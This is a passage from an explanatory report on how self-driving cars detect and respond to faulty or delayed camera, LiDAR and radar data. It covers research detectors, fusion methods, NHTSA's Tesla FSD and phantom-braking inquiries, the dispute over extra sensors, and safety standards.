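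The 2025 study presents a detector for hidden delays that ignores timestamps and compares content. It converts camera and LiDAR data into a shared embedding, then measures the similarity of all nine pairings of the latest three camera frames and three LiDAR scans. If the LiDAR is one frame late, each scan should resemble the previous image more than the current one. A one-class classifier learns the usual pattern of similarities from undisturbed data and flags departures from it.

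| AUROC | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant delay** | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| **Random delay** | 0.918 | 0.881 |

Random delays were harder to detect because some frames still lined up by chance, as they do with ordinary timing variation. The classifier was trained on the first half of each undisturbed test set and tested on the second half, so the results don't show how well it would work in a new city.

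Comparing camera and LiDAR data also can't reveal a delay that affects both equally, because the two still match. The study suggests comparing the sensor data with the car's measured motion. When the car turns, for example, a delayed image would start to rotate after the inertial sensor detects the turn. The study also suggests adding counters that show whether each message is new. Secure timestamps created in the sensor hardware would make some timing errors less likely.

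Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, measured how delayed inputs affected driving rather than perception. Their simulated cars used a camera image, speed and route data, and some inputs arrived ten time steps late. Delays timed to do the most harm raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 6.8 to 35.6 per cent for one learned driving policy and from 2.8 to about 18 per cent for two others. For a policy based on a vision-language model, the share rose from 2 to 62 per cent.

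Random delays did much less damage, causing collisions in 4 to 12 per cent of runs for the first three policies and in at most 2 per cent for the vision-language model. Accidental timing faults may therefore be less dangerous than deliberate ones of the same length. The tests used no LiDAR and covered only one simulated town in clear weather. Xiong and Chang don't propose a way to detect the delays.

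### Deliberate deception

Deceiving one sensor normally makes it disagree with the others, as happened with the poster in Aslam and colleagues' test. But comparing two sensors is much less useful if the same object deceives both.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* showed in 2021 that one physical object could mislead a perception system that combined the two sensors. If such an object misleads both detectors in every frame, disagreement and instability can both stay low. The 2025 timing study cites that paper and later work as evidence that several sensors are not enough to ensure safety.

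Later defences test other kinds of consistency. PercepGuard compares an object's class with its track. Connecting the Dots learns which objects normally occur together and flags a detection that doesn't fit its surroundings. PhyScout checks for conflicts between sensors. All three rely on the deception creating a contradiction. According to the timing study, they could miss LiDAR data that is genuine but delayed, because the objects move plausibly, belong in the scene and may differ only slightly from the camera's view.

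The study's detector closes part of that gap. The researchers tested it only on constant and random delays, and they warn that it may fail against someone who adapts to it. A defender would therefore need to test it on kinds of deception that weren't used to design it.

A physical object that fools two detectors still occupies space, so radar or a LiDAR obstacle check that uses no machine learning may detect it. But the LiDAR check would need its own tests against deceptive objects, since a shape or material that returns few laser points could make it less reliable too.

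## What a vehicle does with the warning

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle still has time to respond. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in 1.7 seconds and 12 metres if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. At a more comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs 4.6 seconds and 32 metres. The table uses these figures to estimate how much warning each response needs, starting with the mildest. The estimates don't include any delay in raising the alarm.

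| Response | Warning needed at 50 km/h | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Give the doubted sensor less weight** | About 0.1 seconds, or one frame | Loses good data if the monitor blames the wrong sensor |
| **Treat the disputed space as occupied** | 1.7 seconds to stop hard, 4.6 to stop comfortably | The car brakes for objects that don't exist |
| **Slow to 30 km/h** | 1.9 seconds at the comfortable rate | Longer journeys, and traffic behind has to slow too |
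| **Alert the driver or remote staff** | Several seconds, often ten or more | People learn to ignore frequent false alerts |
| **Stop safely** | 4.6 seconds in the lane, longer to reach the kerb | A stationary car can cause a crash |

A vehicle can quickly reduce the weight it gives a sensor, but the monitor first has to identify the faulty one. Reducing the weight also helps little if fog has degraded the other sensors too.

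When sensors disagree about whether a space is occupied, the car can treat it as occupied without deciding which sensor is right. If hitting a pedestrian does 100 times as much harm as braking for nothing, braking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a pedestrian is there exceeds about 1 per cent. But the nuScenes detectors disagreed about roughly ten objects per frame, so a car that reacted to all of them would hardly move. It would have to limit this response to space in or near its path.

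Slowing down gives the system more time to resolve a disagreement. If the disagreement is about a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h has 1.3 seconds before it must brake hard. At 30 km/h it has 3.1 seconds. Slowing is therefore a sensible response to general doubt, such as that caused by glare, when the monitor can't link the doubt to a particular object.

An alert disrupts traffic little but works slowly, because a person has to notice it, understand the scene and act. In the Uber crash, an alarm at the first repeated change of class would have left the operator about two seconds to do this. Remote staff also have to wait for the video to reach them, so they can probably help most once the car has slowed or stopped.

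Stopping is not always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the crashes can't be attributed to a perception warning, but they show why a car should leave the traffic lane if it can.

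### Fusion that adjusts to doubtful data

Some fusion networks adjust each sensor's influence in every frame. *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for camera, LiDAR and radar. For each cell of the bird's-eye-view map, it measures how far a sensor's features are from the closest stored training example. A large distance can mean either a degraded sensor or an unfamiliar but valid scene, so a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, refines the estimate using the wider scene. The system then weakens the features in doubtful cells and gives each sensor an overall weight.

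Even if the camera had the highest possible uncertainty and the other two sensors had none, the published settings would reduce the camera's overall weight only from 33 to about 18 per cent. The formula includes a term for how much the sensors' uncertainties differ, but this term adds the same amount to every sensor, which makes the weights more equal. Most of the protection against a bad camera may therefore come from weakening individual cells.

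Wang and colleagues tested the system on aiMotive, a driving dataset that includes night and rain, and on copies of it with artificial blur, wrong exposure or LiDAR noise. In one experiment, they compared the full fusion method with a version without its attention and weighting steps.

| Average precision | Clean data | Degraded data |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the adaptive steps** | 65.8 | 61.3 |
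| **With all of them** | 73.4 | 68.9 |
| **Gain** | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The gain is almost the same on both kinds of data, so degradation still lowers performance by about 4.5 points. This suggests that the method improves fusion in general more than it compensates for faults.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, the full system scores 68.4 on clean data instead of 73.4, and it beats its baseline by only 2.5 points. Two ordinary fusion networks, BEVFusion and MSMDFusion, come within 0.7 points of the full system on clean data and do slightly better than it in rain. Wang and colleagues also compare their uncertainty estimates with four earlier methods on degraded data. Their estimates beat the best of these by 3.4 points for motion blur and 2.8 for under-exposure, but by only about 0.5 for over-exposure and for LiDAR noise.

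The system takes 0.70 seconds to process each frame on a desktop graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time. This delay would use up more than half of the 1.3 seconds in the pedestrian example. Without the vision-language model, the system still takes 0.67 seconds per frame.

The training method could also make monitoring harder. It pulls features in doubtful regions towards the stored normal examples and pulls the sensors' features together elsewhere. A separate monitor that compares those features might then detect fewer conflicts.

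Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RCT-AD*, use a camera-only system's past in place of a second sensor. Each frame gets a reliability score from 0 to 1:

R = 0.25 × overlap with the previous map + 0.30 × detection confidence + 0.15 × segmentation certainty + 0.20 × stability of tracked objects + 0.10 × image quality

If R is below 0.85, the system blends the current features with the most reliable stored ones, after correcting for the car's movement. With a current score of 0.6 and a stored score of 0.9, the blend is 40 per cent current and 60 per cent stored. The system repeats this until the score is high enough. If the score is still too low after a set number of attempts, the system uses the stored features alone.

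This treats temporal instability as a sign of error and has the usual weaknesses of such checks. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van makes the scene less stable, and blending in stored features from when she was hidden could weaken the evidence that she is there. Conversely, a frame with an image quality of zero but perfect values for everything else would score 0.90 and pass, so a network that is steadily and confidently wrong could go uncorrected.

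On the nuScenes validation set, the reliability module raised mean average precision from 50.8 to 52.9, and the whole system took 139 milliseconds per frame. A smaller version scored 48.1 on the nuScenes detection score with memory but no reliability check, and 55.6 with both, so selecting which frames to remember seems important. But Dey and colleagues measured these gains only on ordinary data and ran no test with controlled degradation.

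Neither system necessarily reports a problem to the planner. If fusion compensates for a bad camera without reporting it, the car may continue at full speed with one fewer working sensor.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on a person to take over when its perception fails. In mid-2021 the company began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when conditions had degraded the cameras' view, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

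In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, the regulator opened a preliminary inquiry covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

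NHTSA also describes crashes in similar conditions in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A temporal check might catch the lost tracks, but not the vehicles that were never detected. A system without a second kind of sensor depends on recognising the glare, fog or dust to guard against those misses.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

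In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the details needed to judge whether warnings came in time. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August. As of early December, there seems to be no published outcome.

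Each of these steps adds to the distance a car needs to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in fog. Its system takes one second to recognise the fog and another to issue an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. The car covers 105 metres before braking starts and another 56 metres before it stops. If a stopped vehicle becomes visible only 100 metres away and the process starts at that moment, the car hits it even though every step worked. To stop in time, the car would have to be travelling at about 75 km/h or less.

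The fog itself therefore has to trigger the warning, before there is anything to hit, and the car should probably slow down without waiting for the driver. NHTSA has questioned Tesla about public statements that include a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that may be slower to react to a silent yellow message.

Radar copes with fog better than cameras do, so it might have detected some of the vehicles ahead. But the investigators did not measure how much difference it would have made, since they did not compare the crashes with similar drives by cars that used radar. The estimate of three in nine concerns a software update. There is also no crash rate, because the published findings don't say how far the cars drove in such conditions. An internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" may bear on whether radar would have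 helped. NHTSA calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception and has asked for all related material.

### Whether extra sensors create risk

In an August 2025 post reproduced in Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous*, Musk wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. He argued that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", because when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which to trust. He was replying to the head of Uber, who favoured combining cameras, radar and lidar.

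Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them, according to Electrek (2025). When Tesla dropped radar, IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* called the approach controversial because a single kind of sensor provides no redundancy.

Waymo takes the opposite position. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that multiple kinds of sensor are indispensable because each has strengths the others lack and together they provide redundancy. Waymo's description of its sixth-generation system adds that the cameras clean themselves and that LiDAR and radar maintain perception when a camera's view is limited.

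Musk also claimed that sensor conflict is why Waymo's cars can't drive on highways. Futurism called this untrue because Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and not yet with paying passengers. By February 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving fully autonomously on "an expanding network of freeways".

Musk's question combines two issues, how hard it is to resolve a conflict and how useful it is to know that one exists. Suppose a camera detector misses 10 of 1,000 vehicles and reports no false ones. An added radar detects 8 of those 10 but also reports 50 vehicles that don't exist. A further check on radar-only reports removes 40 false reports and one real one.

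| System | Vehicles missed | Unneeded reactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera only** | 10 | 0 |
| **Both, and the camera always wins** | 10 | 0 |
| **Both, and the car reacts to either** | 2 | 50 |
| **Both, with the further check** | 3 | 10 |

Removing the radar ends the conflicts but doesn't prevent any of the ten misses. The conflicts reveal eight of those misses. Whether that information is worth having depends on how much harm the unneeded reactions do and how well the system can filter them.

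The example assumes that the software can ignore the radar at will, which favors extra sensors. A network with learned fusion may be unable to do this. BEVFusion lost much of its accuracy when its LiDAR data came one frame late, which shows how much damage a faulty extra sensor can do. This supports Musk's concern about badly resolved conflicts, but it is also a reason for better timing checks and for keeping a separate camera detector that can take over.

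Using only cameras doesn't remove ambiguity. Two cameras with overlapping views can disagree, and so can successive frames from one camera. The system still has to resolve these conflicts, but with less independent evidence than if it also used other kinds of sensors.

Neither company's driving record settles the question. Waymo's record over 200 million miles depends on its detailed maps, training and choice of routes as well as its sensors. It also depends on a separate safety layer, which Waymo says checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. If that layer used the same list of objects as the planner, it would miss any pedestrian missing from the list. A fair test of the sensors would compare otherwise similar systems with and without radar or LiDAR on the same roads.

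### How a regulator judged unneeded braking

The strongest practical objection to acting on every doubt is that the car will brake unnecessarily. The regulator, NHTSA, examined this problem in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 after drivers complained of "phantom braking". Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates.

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many reported sunshine and shadows on the road. The deceleration they described ranges from about 1.5 metres per second squared to almost 9, which is close to emergency braking.

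The investigators identified no collisions, and NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency announced the decision on 2 July. NHTSA said that the cars stayed in their lanes, that the gap to the vehicles behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision, and that drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator. It also cited Tesla's software updates in early 2022 and the fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

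The decision therefore depended on how much danger the braking caused as well as how often it happened. That favours brief, moderate slowing in response to uncertain warnings. For example, if a car slows by 15 miles per hour over two seconds and the vehicle behind does not react, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres in that time, which is a small part of a 60-metre gap but almost half of a 15-metre one. A monitor could consider the traffic behind when choosing how hard to brake.

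Other developers can draw only limited conclusions from this. NHTSA states that closing the inquiry does not rule out a safety defect. A driverless car also has nobody to press the accelerator, so an unneeded slowdown could last longer or end in a full stop.

The inquiry is also relevant to the dispute over radar. Some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021, so removing radar evidently did not end unnecessary braking. The timing does not prove that the switch caused the braking, and complaints also rose with publicity.

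Changes meant to reduce false braking may cause a vehicle to miss more real obstacles in poor visibility. In its visibility inquiry, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and braking in such conditions, and to describe any effect on missed detections. Raising an alarm threshold involves the same trade-off, because it reduces false alarms but can also suppress correct ones.

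### What standards and rules require

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component fault. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that can trigger a perception failure, reduce the resulting risk and keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are in use. The standard does not set a universal false alarm rate or warning time.

UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific, but it covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane while the driver remains available to take over. The system must be able to detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by refusing to activate, returning control to the driver or slowing down. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. After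 a severe failure, the car can begin the manoeuvre at once.

At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 113 metres to stop. The total of 413 metres is longer than the 250-metre range of the radars on the nuScenes car, so the system must keep detecting and avoiding obstacles after it has signalled for help.
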